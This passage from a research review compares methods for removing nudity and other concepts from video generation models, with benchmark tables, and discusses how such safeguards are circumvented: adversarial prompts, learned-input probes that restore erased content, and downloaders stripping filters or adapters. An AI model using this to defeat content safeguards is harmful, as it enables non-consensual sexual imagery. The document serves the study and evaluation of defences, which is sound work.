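Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prediction has two entries instead of about two million. The original model gives (0.4, 1.0) for the empty prompt and (0.6, 0.9) for "nudity", so the word adds (0.2, −0.1). With η = 3, the target is (0.4 − 0.6, 1.0 + 0.3) = (−0.2, 1.3). Before training, v′ gives (0.6, 0.9) for "nudity", so the loss is 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80. If v′ ignored the word, it would give (0.4, 1.0) and the loss would still be 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45, because the loss reaches zero only when the word "nudity"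 steers the clip away from nudity.

The method needs no sexual footage because the original model generates the noisy clips. The software starts with pure noise, runs the original model to denoise it using a prompt for the concept, and stops partway to get a noisy clip xₜ.

ESD would use only the concept's name as the training prompt. Ye and colleagues found this too narrow for video. After they removed "beagle dog" this way, the model still produced a good beagle when the prompt put the dog on a grassy lawn. Current video models are designed for long, detailed prompts, and many services use a language model to expand what the user types. Ye and colleagues therefore used a version of Llama 3 without safety training to write detailed scenes around the concept, and trained the video model on those prompts.

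*Confining the change.* Training on a beagle on a lawn can damage lawns too. In CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo, text and video pass through the same attention layers, which compute how strongly each patch of video relates to each word. The patches that relate strongly to the concept's words form a mask M. An extra loss term penalises any change outside it:

L_loc = average over layers of ‖ o ⊙ (1 − M) ‖²

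Here, o is the change that the new weights make at a layer, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Inside the mask, 1 − M is zero, so the change adds no penalty.

*Protecting other concepts.* The researchers also choose a neighbouring concept that removal is likely to harm. For nudity they chose "person". On clips of ordinary people, the new model has to give the same predictions as the old one:

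L_pre = average of ‖ v′(xₜ, t, person) − v(xₜ, t, person) ‖²

The full loss is L_unlearn + α·L_loc + β·L_pre. HunyuanVideo needed α = β = 5, while training for CogVideoX used β = 0, which removes the protection term, L_pre.

Ye and colleagues then switched off one part at a time on HunyuanVideo. VBench's "object class" score measures whether the video contains the everyday object that the prompt names.

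| Version of HunyuanVideo | Nudity rate | Object class |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 88.6 |
| Full method, η = 3 | 12.7% | 87.0 |
| Without varied prompts | 50.7% | 86.2 |
| Without confining the change | 0.5% | 81.8 |
| Without protecting "person" | 8.4% | 68.4 |
| Full method, η = 7 | 1.2% | 73.5 |

The varied prompts matter most for removal. Without them, the nudity rate falls by 27 points instead of 65. The other two terms keep the model working but leave some nudity in its output. All three versions that bring the rate below 10% lose at least six points on object class, so a developer who wanted almost no nudity in this test would have a worse product to release.

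Training HunyuanVideo to stop producing one concept takes about two hours on one V100, an older Nvidia processor. *Pulling The REINS* (2026), which proposes steering instead, describes safety fine-tuning as expensive, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. The expense would come from removing many concepts or repairing the damage to video quality.

The researchers insert small adapters after each attention layer and spend the two hours training them, leaving the original weights unchanged. Ye and colleagues describe these adapters as linear, so a developer could probably merge them into the neighbouring weights before an open release.

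### Three later methods

T2VUnlearning needs a training run for every concept. Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues replace the training with a direct calculation in *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector* (2025; published at ICLR 2026). They write five pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a blonde woman with and without clothes. They run the model on each prompt, record its internal state at a chosen layer, and subtract the safe state from the unsafe one for each pair. The average of the five differences is the refusal vector r, an estimate of the direction in which the model represents nudity.

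To suppress the concept, one removes the part of any internal state x that lies along r:

x̃ = x − λ·⟨x, r̂⟩·r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, ⟨x, r̂⟩ measures how much of x points that way, and λ is the strength. With λ = 1, an invented state (3, 4) and a nudity direction (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). A state with nothing along r stays as it was. The next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, so the developer can build the subtraction into the matrix once and for all:

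W̃ = W·(I − λ·r̂·r̂ᵀ)

The model file keeps its size, generation takes no longer, and there is no extra part for a user to delete.

The direction for nudity overlaps with the directions for "woman" and "man", so Facchiano and colleagues compare the differences with the model's states on neutral prompts and keep the part that is specific to the concept. On the open model Open-Sora, the simple average cut the share of pornographic videos from 44.7% to 18.0%. The refined version cut it to 13.4%, a smaller improvement than one might expect.

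Facchiano and colleagues found by trial that layers 17 and 18 worked best. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) presents CLEAR, a method that includes the choice of layer. CLEAR works in the text encoder, where some layers separate a concept from similar concepts much better than others. In one test on Wan 2.2's 5-billion-parameter model, intervening at layer 6 cut the nudity rate from 67% to 2%, but the score for how well the video matched the prompt overall fell from 23.1 to 10.2. At layer 22 the match score was 18.5, but the nudity rate was still 28%.

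CLEAR uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an internal state as a long list of features, most of them zero. Xie and colleagues feed it pairs of prompts with and without the concept. Features that are also active without the concept get a low weight, because other content relies on them. The search for a layer to edit starts across all layers and gradually narrows to the one where the concept's own features stand out most, which was layer 18 for nudity. During generation, the software computes the concept's features at that layer and subtracts them.

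CLEAR steers the model during generation and leaves the diffusion weights unchanged, though the paper calls this erasure. Anyone who downloads the model can switch the steering off.

CleanVideo addresses a different weakness. The refusal vector applies the same edit to every frame, every region and every prompt, but a naked figure takes shape gradually during denoising, occupies part of the picture and moves. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CleanVideo*, insert modules whose strength varies:

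h′ = h + Rᵀ( g ⊙ (A·h + b − R·h) )

The matrix R picks out a few directions in the internal state h, four of them in the smaller CogVideoX model. A·h + b gives the values that those directions should have in a harmless version of the scene, and g, between 0 and 1, sets how far to move towards them. Each entry of g is the product of three numbers, computed from the picture so far, the denoising step and the prompt. If all three are 0.9, g is 0.73. If the prompt's number is only 0.05, g drops to 0.04 and the module does almost nothing. (These values are invented.)

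Liao and colleagues also use a different training target from T2VUnlearning's. They pair each harmful prompt with a harmless copy in which only the concept changes, so that a naked swimmer becomes one in a swimsuit. They then train the modified model to make the same prediction for the harmful prompt as the original model makes for the harmless copy. This teaches the model what to generate instead, whereas T2VUnlearning only pushes it away from nudity. A second loss term keeps g near zero on harmless prompts.

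The variable gate is a drawback for an open release. It depends on the prompt and the picture, so no fixed change to a weight matrix can reproduce it, and the modules have to remain separate. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no security against someone who removes the modules.

### Results under ordinary prompts

The next table gives results for plain-language requests for nudity. Adversarial prompts, which get more nudity through, come later in the report. Some researchers report the nudity rate, which is a share of frames, and others report the share of videos that a judge or detector flags.

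In *FADE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) removed 16 concepts from a single model by editing its weights directly and adding one adapter per concept, whose strength varies from frame to frame. They also ran the refusal vector on the same model, which provides an independent test of that method.

| Method and model | Prompts | Before → after | Quality, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2VUnlearning, HunyuanVideo | 50 detailed prompts by Ye and colleagues | 78.1% → 12.7% of frames | Object class 88.6 → 87.0 |
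| T2VUnlearning, CogVideoX-5B | 100 prompts of the same kind | 61.8% → 16.5% of frames | No VBench scores |
| Refusal vector, Open-Sora | T2VSafetyBench, pornography | 44.7% → 13.4% of videos | No VBench scores |
| Refusal vector, ZeroScope | SafeSora, sexual | 51.5% → 9.1% of videos | No VBench scores |
| Refusal vector, Wan 2.1 (1.3B), run by Li and colleagues | I2P | 84% → 54% of frames | Mean of five VBench scores 85.0 → 79.9 |
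| FADE, Wan 2.1 (1.3B) | I2P | 84% → 19% of frames | Mean of five VBench scores 85.0 → 84.2 |
| CLEAR, Wan 2.2 (5B) | Nudity prompts | 67.3% → 11.1% of frames | Imaging quality 69.1 → 69.3, overall consistency 23.1 → 17.5 |
| CleanVideo, CogVideoX-2B | SafeSora, sexual | 20.3% → 1.7% of videos | Imaging quality 61.2 → 57.8, object class 88.8 → 87.9 |
| CleanVideo, HunyuanVideo | SafeSora, sexual | 26.8% → 7.5% of videos | Imaging quality 56.3 → 55.8, object class 96.4 → 96.2 |

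In their developers' own tests, all the methods remove most of the nudity. Facchiano and colleagues report average reductions of 36.3% and 58.2% across several kinds of harm, but these figures are percentage points. The relative reductions are larger, at 74% and 85%.

Tests by other researchers have found more damage to video quality than Ye and colleagues reported. When Xie and colleagues ran T2VUnlearning on CogVideoX-2B, the nudity rate fell from 56.1% to 19.6%, almost exactly as Ye and colleagues had reported for that model, but imaging quality also fell, from 46.7 to 38.0. Ye and colleagues had published only two VBench scores, both for HunyuanVideo, and neither measures how sharp or clean the picture is. On HunyuanVideo, Liao and colleagues found that T2VUnlearning lowered the object class score by 6 points and subject consistency by 9, compared with the losses of about 1.6 and 0.8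 that Ye and colleagues had found. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *EraseAnything++* that the main subject of a clip often disappears or degrades along with the removed concept.

All of these critics were promoting rival methods and had little reason to tune T2VUnlearning carefully. Their results also disagree. Xie and colleagues found that using T2VUnlearning to remove everyday objects, such as parachutes, cut their presence in Wan 2.2's output from 62% to 25% of frames. Li and colleagues found a fall from 78% to only 66% in Wan 2.1's. The models differ, and Li and colleagues removed all the objects from a single model, which T2VUnlearning was not designed for. That may also have hurt the refusal vector. Still, the gap between 13% on Open-Sora and 54% on Wan is large, and Wan is the family people use most for sexual video.

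CLEAR reduced overall consistency, which measures how well the video matches the whole prompt, by about a quarter. Some drop is unavoidable, because a clothed figure matches a request for nudity less well. But T2VUnlearning reduced consistency by only 6% on the same model, with a nudity rate of 18.6%. When Xie and colleagues raised CLEAR's strength setting from 10 to 12, the nudity rate dropped to 3.2% and consistency fell to 9.3, which probably means the videos had little to do with the request.

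CleanVideo has the most complete quality check, with all 16 VBench scores on harmless prompts. On CogVideoX-2B, the unweighted average of these scores fell from 68.9 to 67.7. The largest drop in points was for human actions, from 93.8 to 89.5, which fits the expectation that removing nudity would damage how the model generates people. Aesthetic and imaging quality each fell by about 3.5 points.

The methods with the best scores are less useful than some others for an open release. CLEAR works outside the diffusion weights, and CleanVideo's modules can be removed. FADE's adapters depend on the frame and the denoising step, and its weight edit blends the original matrices with the edited ones during generation, so a working release would have to include the originals. The refusal vector is built directly into the weights and stays there, but it left the most nudity of the methods in the table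 when outsiders tested it on Wan. T2VUnlearning is a compromise if the developer merges its adapters into the weights, with some loss of picture quality.

### Why video is harder than still images

A video model has to suppress a concept in every frame, and current methods sometimes miss a few. Li and colleagues saw removed objects disappear from most of a clip but return briefly in the middle, often with a flicker. They measure this as the gap between the worst frame and the average frame. When they removed the part of FADE that varies its strength by frame, the average presence of removed objects hardly changed, at 4.2% against 4.9%, but the gap grew from 2.7 to 8.5 points. Fan and colleagues describe a related problem in longer clips, where small errors build up from frame to frame. To address it, they remove the concept from a few reference frames and carry the change through to the rest.

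Motion also makes removal harder, because a concept can be a movement that no single frame shows. *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) treats removing movements as a separate problem. Overly aggressive removal can also leave a clip nearly still. Several VBench scores hide this failure, because a nearly still clip is very consistent from frame to frame and so scores well on them.

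Many removal methods for images also rely on an older design, since they edit the cross-attention layers through which the prompt influences the image. CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo have no separate cross-attention layers. Wan 2.1 does, but when Li and colleagues applied four image methods to it, the best reduced the share of frames containing the targeted objects only from 78% to 54%, and all four badly degraded video quality. Newer models also tend to process prompts with T5, a language model that represents sentences as wholes. Fan and colleagues found that this makes it harder to identify which other concepts are close to the target and need protection.

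Video takes so much computing power that researchers use short clips. FADE trains on clips of 17 frames but has to work on clips of 81. CleanVideo uses 17 frames for both training and testing, so the low rates it reports are weak evidence of whether a concept would return later in a full-length clip.

### What a detector misses

Most of these results depend on NudeNet, a free program that detects exposed body parts in single images, and its settings greatly affect the results. Ye and colleagues count a frame if it gets any nudity-related label. Liao and colleagues count only four labels, which cover breasts, genitals and anus, and require a confidence above 0.6. Both groups tested the unmodified HunyuanVideo on a set of explicit prompts called Ring-A-Bell. Ye and colleagues flagged 70% of the frames, while Liao and colleagues flagged 62% of the videos. With the same detector settings and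 clips, the share of videos with at least one flagged frame could not be lower than the share of flagged frames, so the difference is most likely due to Liao and colleagues' stricter labels.

The 84% for the unmodified Wan 2.1 looks odd for a similar reason. I2P also contains prompts about violence and hate, few of which should produce nudity. Li and colleagues probably counted a broad range of labels. If so, part of the remaining 19% may be harmless too.

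A detector of exposed skin also misses clothed people having sex and sexual movements that look innocent frame by frame. It counts a blurred or deformed body as a successful removal because it no longer recognises the body. Human judges would catch such cases, but the blind study in *FADE*, where people's ratings agreed closely with the automatic scores, covered objects such as golf balls and churches. Any score of this kind measures only what the model generated for particular prompts, so it can't show whether the weights still hold the ability to produce the content.

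The test prompts are also narrow. Ye and colleagues wrote theirs with the same procedure as their training prompts, which favours their method. However, the method also removed over 80% of the most explicit detections on human-written prompts. More importantly, every result in the table comes from text prompts alone. Someone who wants to make a fake nude video of a classmate would start from a photograph, and these tests do not measure how often a treated model would produce the video.

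## Do filters and steering during generation hold up?

Filters and steering don't change a model's weights. They control the model's input, its output, or the steps in between. An operator can add a new forbidden subject in minutes, without training.

Suppose an operator wants no garbage trucks in its videos, and a user types "a garbage truck drives past a church". Researchers often test these methods on garbage trucks and churches because standard image classifiers recognise both.

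### Filters before and after generation

A keyword filter refuses any prompt that contains a phrase on its forbidden list, such as "garbage truck". It allows "a refuse lorry drives past a church" unless somebody has listed "refuse lorry" too. A prompt classifier is meant to detect meaning rather than exact words. A simple one converts the prompt into numbers and blocks it if they are close to the numbers for a forbidden phrase, so it would probably catch the lorry prompt.

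An output filter checks the finished frames and blocks the clip if it finds a truck, regardless of the prompt. Clever wording is less effective against this kind of filter, but the operator has already used the compute to generate the clip, and blocking it also withholds harmless content such as the church.

*T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested four generators with different filters and has become a standard test of video safeguards. It covers 12 kinds of harm: explicit sexual content, borderline sexual content, violence, gore, disturbing content, misuse of public figures, discrimination, politically sensitive content, illegal activities, misinformation, copyright infringement and "temporal risk", where each frame looks harmless but the sequence does not, as when a billboard spells out a swear word in two halves. Some later papers count 14 categories because they split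 temporal risk into three.

The 2024 version has 4,400 prompts. Real users wrote 2,325 of them, GPT-4 generated 1,230, and the other 845 are adversarial. GPT-4 also judges the videos. It receives one frame per second and gives a score, and a video that scores above 50% counts as unsafe. As a check, 60 volunteers watched the full videos, with at least three volunteers per video. The correlation between their ratings and GPT-4's was above 0.8 in eight of the 12 categories, but only 0.60 for disturbing content. Sampling one frame per second can also miss a forbidden object that appears briefly.

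The table gives the share of videos that GPT-4 judged unsafe.

| Generator | Filters | Explicit sexual content | Violence | Politically sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pika | Prompt only | 22% | 54% | 11% |
| Gen2 | Output only | 0.4% | 64% | 59% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Prompt and output | 0.1% | 57% | 70% |
| Open-Sora 1.1 | None | 49% | 96% | 32% |

The two generators with an output filter produced almost no explicit sexual content. Pika's prompt filter let much more of it through but did well on political content, which Miao and colleagues attribute to the filter's ability to spot keywords. All four generators often produced violence. But the generators differ in much besides their filters, and a weak model can look safe because it can't follow the request. Pika scored 81% on temporal risk and the others 10% or less, apparently because only Pika could generate the necessary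 frame-to-frame changes.

Image-to-video generators take a prompt and an opening picture, and a filter can check either one. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) tested a separate filter on each, and the prompt filter worked better. A picture of hands beside a knife can open a cooking video or a video of self-harm, and only the prompt shows which one the user wants.

### Negative prompts

A negative prompt is a description of unwanted content that takes the place of the empty prompt in the guidance formula. If p is the user's prompt and n is "garbage truck", the direction the software uses becomes

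g = v(n) + w·[ v(p) − v(n) ]

with the noisy clip xₜ and the noise level t left out for brevity. The bracket holds whatever p asks for beyond a garbage truck, which in the example is mainly the church. A guidance scale w well above 1 exaggerates that part, so the church stays and the truck should fade.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *VideoEraser* that if the prompt leads to nearly the same prediction as the negative prompt, the bracket is close to zero. Then g is close to v(n), the direction for generating a garbage truck, so the safeguard can fail when the request matches the forbidden content most closely.

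In tests on the open model AnimateDiff, a negative prompt cut a classifier's average score for garbage trucks from 72% to 19%. For sexual content, the harmfulness score that GPT-4o assigned fell only from 90% to 82%. *Pulling The REINS* makes the related criticism that guidance away from words such as "nudity" acts through the text pathway, which adversarial prompts can also exploit.

### SAFREE and VideoEraser

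SAFREE (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) edits the prompt after the text encoder has turned it into numbers. The operator supplies a few phrases for the forbidden concept, and the encoder converts them into directions. SAFREE leaves out each word of the user's prompt in turn, averages the remaining words and measures how far the average lies from the forbidden directions. If leaving out a word moves the average unusually far away, that word was pulling it towards the forbidden concept.

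Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forbidden direction is (1, 0), "garbage truck" is (4, 1) and "church" is (0, 3). Without "garbage truck", the average of the remaining words is (0, 3), which is 3 away from the forbidden direction. Without "church", it is (4, 1), which is only 1 away. Because leaving out "garbage truck" puts the prompt farther from the forbidden direction, SAFREE marks that term and removes the part of it that lies along that direction, leaving (0, 1) and keeping "church" unchanged. A second projection keeps the edited term within the space that the original prompt spans.

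The software uses the edited prompt for only some of the denoising steps. A formula sets the number of steps based on how much the edit changed the prompt, and with the published settings it gives between five and nine.

In Yoon and colleagues' own test on CogVideoX-5B, the share of sexual prompts that yielded unsafe videos fell from 76% to 30%. For violence it fell from 80% to 59%, and for racism from 73% to 64%. One likely reason the drop was largest for sexual prompts is that a few phrases can describe nudity fairly well, while racism in a video depends on who does what to whom.

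VideoEraser finds and edits the suspicious words in much the same way, then adds a push away from the concept during denoising:

g = v(∅) + w·{ [ v(p′) − v(∅) ] − μ·[ v(n) − v(∅) ] }

Here p′ is the edited prompt and μ sets the strength of the push. The first bracket steers towards the church and whatever remains of the truck, and the second steers away from the truck. μ starts small and grows during denoising, so that the layout can form first. The formula starts from the empty prompt rather than from "garbage truck", which is meant to avoid the flaw in negative prompts. But μ is proportional to the gap between v(p′) and v(n), so the push weakens as the edited prompt gets closer to the forbidden concept, and removing the concept then depends more on the word editing.

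On AnimateDiff, VideoEraser cut the garbage truck score from 72% to 3%, compared with 51% for SAFREE. The score for sexual content fell to 29%, compared with 41% for SAFREE. But the classifier's score for objects that should have stayed fell from 72% to 60%, averaged over ten removed objects. Generating a video also takes about 1.4 times as long with VideoEraser, unless the operator has the hardware to run the extra predictions in parallel.

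Chen and Feng (2026) got much worse results in *Inference-Time Concept Suppression and Video-Centric Evaluation for Text-to-Video Models*. When they ran VideoEraser on CogVideoX, garbage trucks still appeared in 58% of frames. They counted a video as a failure if the object appeared in at least four of 16 sampled frames, and by that standard VideoEraser failed in 70% of videos. For nudity, VideoEraser and SAFREE each failed in 48%.

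The two methods' results diverged when Chen and Feng switched to adversarial prompts for nudity, with VideoEraser failing 78% of the time and SAFREE only 14%. But with SAFREE, a person remained in just 26% of the frames that had originally shown one, compared with 80% for VideoEraser. Much of SAFREE's apparent success therefore came from removing people from the video, which would make it a poor safeguard for a film studio.

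Chen and Feng propose SIRUS, which also combines word editing with steering during denoising. It failed on 24% of the adversarial prompts and kept people in 73% of the frames. On Wan 2.2, it failed on 26% of ordinary nudity prompts and lengthened generation from about 12 minutes to 16.

### SafeCA and TrajShield

*SafeCA* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared five defences on 280 adversarial prompts from T2VSafetyBench. One defence, T2VShield, rewrites the prompt and then checks the finished video. It might rewrite the example prompt as "a vehicle drives past a church" and then check the video for a truck.

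SafeCA, the group's own method, works without a list of forbidden concepts. The researchers run harmless prompts through the model and record how strongly the video responds to each word in the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. When a word in a new prompt produces an unusually strong response, SafeCA weakens that word. At the published setting, the first of three corrections reduces the influence of a word two standard deviations over the limit to about a quarter. The garbage truck prompt would probably pass unchanged because nothing about it is unusual. The design assumes separate cross-attention layers, which HunyuanVideo lacks.

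The next table shows attack success rates. Liang and colleagues don't name the model they used for their main comparison, but they repeated the comparison on two open models, Open-Sora and CogVideo.

| Defence | Main comparison (model not named) | Open-Sora | CogVideo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Keyword detection | 45% | 50% | 49% |
| VideoEraser | 43% | 42% | 31% |
| SAFREE | 40% | 38% | 37% |
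| T2VShield | 30% | 30% | 34% |
| SafeCA | 24% | 23% | 28% |

With 280 prompts, each figure in the main comparison has a margin of error of five or six percentage points. The differences between keyword detection, VideoEraser and SAFREE could therefore be due to chance. SafeCA's lead over T2VShield is also less certain than it looks, although it appears in all three columns. The order of the other methods depends on the model. VideoEraser is second best on CogVideo and second worst on Open-Sora.

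The case for SafeCA also rests on speed, but the speed comparison looks unfair. Liang and colleagues list 0.1 seconds per video for SafeCA, 545 for SAFREE and 673 for VideoEraser. Chen and Feng, using a faster processor, found that SAFREE added one second to a three-minute generation and VideoEraser added 82. Liang and colleagues most likely counted the whole generation time for SAFREE and VideoEraser but only the added time for SafeCA.

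Keyword detection has one clear advantage. It leaves harmless videos unchanged, while steering often changes them a great deal. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical frames, harmless videos scored 0.34 with SafeCA, 0.19 with SAFREE and 0.11 with VideoEraser. The changed videos aren't necessarily worse, but a user who had set up a scene carefully would notice the difference.

*TrajShield* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) works entirely on the prompt and addresses a risk that word lists miss. The paper gives the example of two men in a heated argument in a parking lot. Nothing in that prompt is forbidden, but a video model has to generate what happens next, and a fight is a plausible continuation. TrajShield uses a language model to separate the scene from the action and predict the action in three stages. It rates the risk of each stage, finds the first unsafe one and rewrites the story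 from there, so the men keep arguing but nobody throws a punch. It would find no danger in the garbage truck prompt and pass it on unchanged.

Zou and colleagues first tested TrajShield on 700 plainly worded unsafe prompts from T2VSafetyBench. For three of the models they also tried simpler prompt defences, with these attack success rates:

| Defence | Pixverse 5.5 | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
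| None added | 70% | 70% | 91% |
| Keyword blacklist | 62% | 59% | 82% |
| Prompt classifier | 46% | 35% | 68% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 31% | 42% | 52% |
| TrajShield | 16% | 16% | 21% |

The keyword blacklist missed most of these prompts even though they weren't disguised. Commercial services normally screen requests themselves, so the first row is also a poor result for their own safeguards. Attacks designed for video succeeded even more often, with the strongest reaching 95% on Sora 2, but with TrajShield, every attack that Zou and colleagues tried succeeded only roughly 6–21% of the time.

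The next test used 50 unsafe real-world prompts from the SafeWatch collection on Pixverse 5.5, Hailuo 2.3, Kling 2.1, Seedance 1.5 Pro, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2. Without TrajShield, between 20% and 48% of the prompts succeeded, depending on the model, and Seedance was the most vulnerable. With TrajShield, the rate was below 6% on every model and zero on Veo and Sora. These results are encouraging, but the test was small. Each prompt counts for two percentage points, and a true success rate of about 6% could still produce zero successes in 50 attempts.

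All six are commercial models that run on their owners' servers. Since TrajShield only rewrites text, it would probably work on Wan too, if whoever ran Wan chose to use it. Its performance depends on the language model that does the rewriting. On Kling, the success rate for gore ranged from 16% to 42% across five language models.

SAFREE, VideoEraser, SafeCA and TrajShield each performed best overall in the paper that introduced them. Other groups seem to have retested only SAFREE and VideoEraser, always in papers proposing a rival method, and their results conflict on which is better. The safest conclusion is that a good defence can prevent perhaps half to three-quarters of the harmful videos that would otherwise be generated, and that keyword lists prevent far fewer.

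### When the user runs the model

Liang and colleagues assume an attacker who can type prompts but cannot reach the model's parameters, such as a customer of a hosted service. The scores above hardly matter for somebody who has downloaded Wan, because that person can remove the defences. A filter is a separate program, and steering is extra code in the loop that generates the video. Without them, the "None" row of the table applies, whether the defence would have scored 45% or 24%.

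In 2022, people who downloaded Stable Diffusion could switch off its filter for sexual images. This required no training data or computing time, unlike retraining a model to restore removed content.

Stable Video Diffusion may show even more clearly that an excellent filter score can be a poor guide to what people do with a model's weights. It has the best score for explicit sexual content in the T2VSafetyBench table, at 0.1%, but Miao and colleagues probably tested a hosted version with filters, because the published weights animate a picture and take no text prompt. When Kamachee and colleagues searched sexual Reddit forums for ten model families in 2025, Stable Video Diffusion had the most mentions.

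A developer who wants steering to keep working after someone downloads the model has to train its effect into the weights. T2VUnlearning does roughly this, so the trained model behaves as if the steering were always on. The edits that SAFREE and VideoEraser make depend on the prompt, so no single change to the weights reproduces them.

Filters still matter where users don't control the software, such as on hosted services. These services can also ban accounts so that a user can't keep trying until a prompt gets through.

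Apps built on open models are in the same position. A video editing app that runs Wan on its own server can filter every request, and its customers can't remove the filter. But the operator has to choose to install the filter, and the operator of a "nudify" app has no reason to do so.

The remaining group is people who run a model at home and keep the default settings. A default filter can spare them nudity they didn't ask for, and it may deter someone acting on impulse. Kamachee and colleagues argue that such small obstacles matter because many people who make sexual deepfakes are minors. They compare these obstacles to removing links to pirated content from search results, which one study found raised legal sales by 11–14%, although determined users could still find the content.

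That argument supports turning filters on by default, as Nvidia does with the guardrails for Cosmos. But many hobbyists download a repackaged model with a ready-made workflow instead of the developer's own package, and whoever assembled that version has already decided whether to include the filter.

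## Is removed content gone from the model, or only suppressed?

Suppose a developer removes garbage trucks from a video model, and a prompt for one now yields an empty street. The model may have lost the ability to generate garbage trucks, or the edit may have only cut the link between the words and the picture. The clip looks the same in both cases. In the second case, the model has residual capacity, meaning its weights retain the ability to produce a removed concept.

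A model's remaining ability to generate removed content matters most in an open release. People who download the weights can give the model inputs that no typed prompt could express, and retraining it to restore a suppressed concept is probably easier than teaching it that concept from scratch.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* why the empty street is weak evidence that the model has forgotten the concept. A model given a meaningless string of letters also produces a clean, coherent picture, so we would expect a coherent picture of something else both from a model that has forgotten the concept and from one that no longer understands the request. Lu and colleagues call the first destruction and the second avoidance.

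T2VUnlearning's main loss gives some reason to expect suppression rather than removal, because it doesn't penalise the model for producing a naked body when the input doesn't describe one.

### What researchers found in image models

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Pham, Marshall and colleagues tested seven safeguards for the image generator Stable Diffusion. They left the model's weights unchanged and used example pictures to compute a new input that works like a made-up word. One safeguard was ESD, the method that T2VUnlearning adapts. Across ten kinds of object, ESD had cut the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object from 78% to 0.2%, but the made-up word raised it to 60%. For each of the seven safeguards, the average share after this attack was between 40% and 80%. Pham and colleagues concluded that the methods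 worked more like input filters than like removal.

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) supports this conclusion in a different way, by measuring how probable pictures of the removed concept still are under the edited model. For many methods, they were about as probable as under the unedited model. Some of the edits seem to have removed only the connection between the text and the concept.

Lu and colleagues ran several tests on the same edited image models. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the removed object. In the third test, the original model did the first fifth of the denoising and the edited model did the rest. The last column gives the recognition rate for unrelated objects, which should stay high.

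| Method | Plain prompt | Learned input | Finishing the original model's picture | Unrelated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, prompt layers only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD, wider edit | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

STEREO, which trains against adversarial prompts, seems to remove a concept almost completely when tested only with plain prompts and learned inputs. More of the concept returns in the third test, though the original model may already have drawn the object's outline by the time the edited model takes over. Gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to be worse at the concept, left very little of it in any of these tests, but also badly damaged the model's ability to generate other objects. Thorough removal therefore seems possible, but few developers would accept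 the damage.

### PROBE

In March 2026, Xie, Zhang and Liu extended the learned-input test to video in *PROBE*. Their own method, CLEAR, competes with T2VUnlearning.

PROBE freezes all the model's weights and leaves the safeguard on. It then searches for an input, again a few made-up words, that makes the model reproduce reference clips of the removed concept. The researchers add those words to ordinary prompts and count how often the concept appears. They argue that anything that comes back must already have been in the weights, because the weights never change.

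They tested three safeguards, negative prompts, SAFREE and T2VUnlearning, on CogVideoX-2B, CogVideoX-5B and the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2. The concepts were nudity, ten everyday objects, and the faces of Barack Obama and Donald Trump, but only nudity was tested in every combination. The table gives the nudity rate after removal, then the rate after the probe.

| Model | Original | Negative prompt | SAFREE | T2VUnlearning |
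|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 56% | 43% → 56% | 35% → 56% | 20% → 29% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 56% | 47% → 62% | 38% → 58% | 11% → 12% |
| Wan 2.2 (5B) | 67% | 56% → 65% | 46% → 52% | 19% → 31% |

We can learn little about the weights from the striking results for negative prompts and SAFREE, because neither method changes the weights, so the concept was certainly still there. PROBE does show that a user can get past the steering without switching it off.

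On CogVideoX-2B and Wan 2.2, the probe restored about a quarter of the nudity that T2VUnlearning had removed. On CogVideoX-5B, it restored 3%. In a separate test on HunyuanVideo, removal cut the nudity rate from 79% to 17%, and the more effective of two versions of the probe raised it to 28%.

T2VUnlearning also did best on objects, which Xie and colleagues tested only on CogVideoX-2B. The classifier recognised the object in 56% of frames from the original model, 7% after removal and 10% after the probe. The rate for golf balls rose from 14% after removal to 24% after the probe, while the rates for garbage trucks and chain saws stayed at zero.

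Xie and colleagues measured how similar generated faces were to the real person's, with 1 being a perfect match. On CogVideoX-2B, Trump's score fell from 0.65 to 0.26 after removal, then rose to 0.30 with the probe. On CogVideoX-5B, it fell from 0.62 to 0.12 after removal, then to about zero with the probe.

### Does the concept come from the weights or from the input?

PROBE uses textual inversion, which *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a test suite for concept removal, describes as a way for users to inject a concept into a frozen model from a few reference images. If a learned input can add a concept that a model lacks, PROBE may partly be adding nudity rather than recovering what the model retained. Its reference clips come from the unedited model, so they contain plenty of information about the removed content.

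Researchers could settle much of this with a control, running the same probe on a video model that had never seen the concept and checking that nothing appeared. Xie and colleagues include no such model, probably because training a video generator from scratch is expensive. They could instead have probed the existing models for something absent from their training data.

Pham and colleagues ran controls on image models. They compared concepts that were common in Stable Diffusion's training data with concepts that were probably missing. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, one on all ten digits and one with a digit left out. In both experiments, textual inversion worked much worse for the missing concepts. That supports the logic of PROBE, but it doesn't rule out some injection, and nobody seems to have repeated the check on video.

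PROBE's failures also count against the injection explanation. It failed to bring back garbage trucks, which an input that could teach a model any concept should have done.

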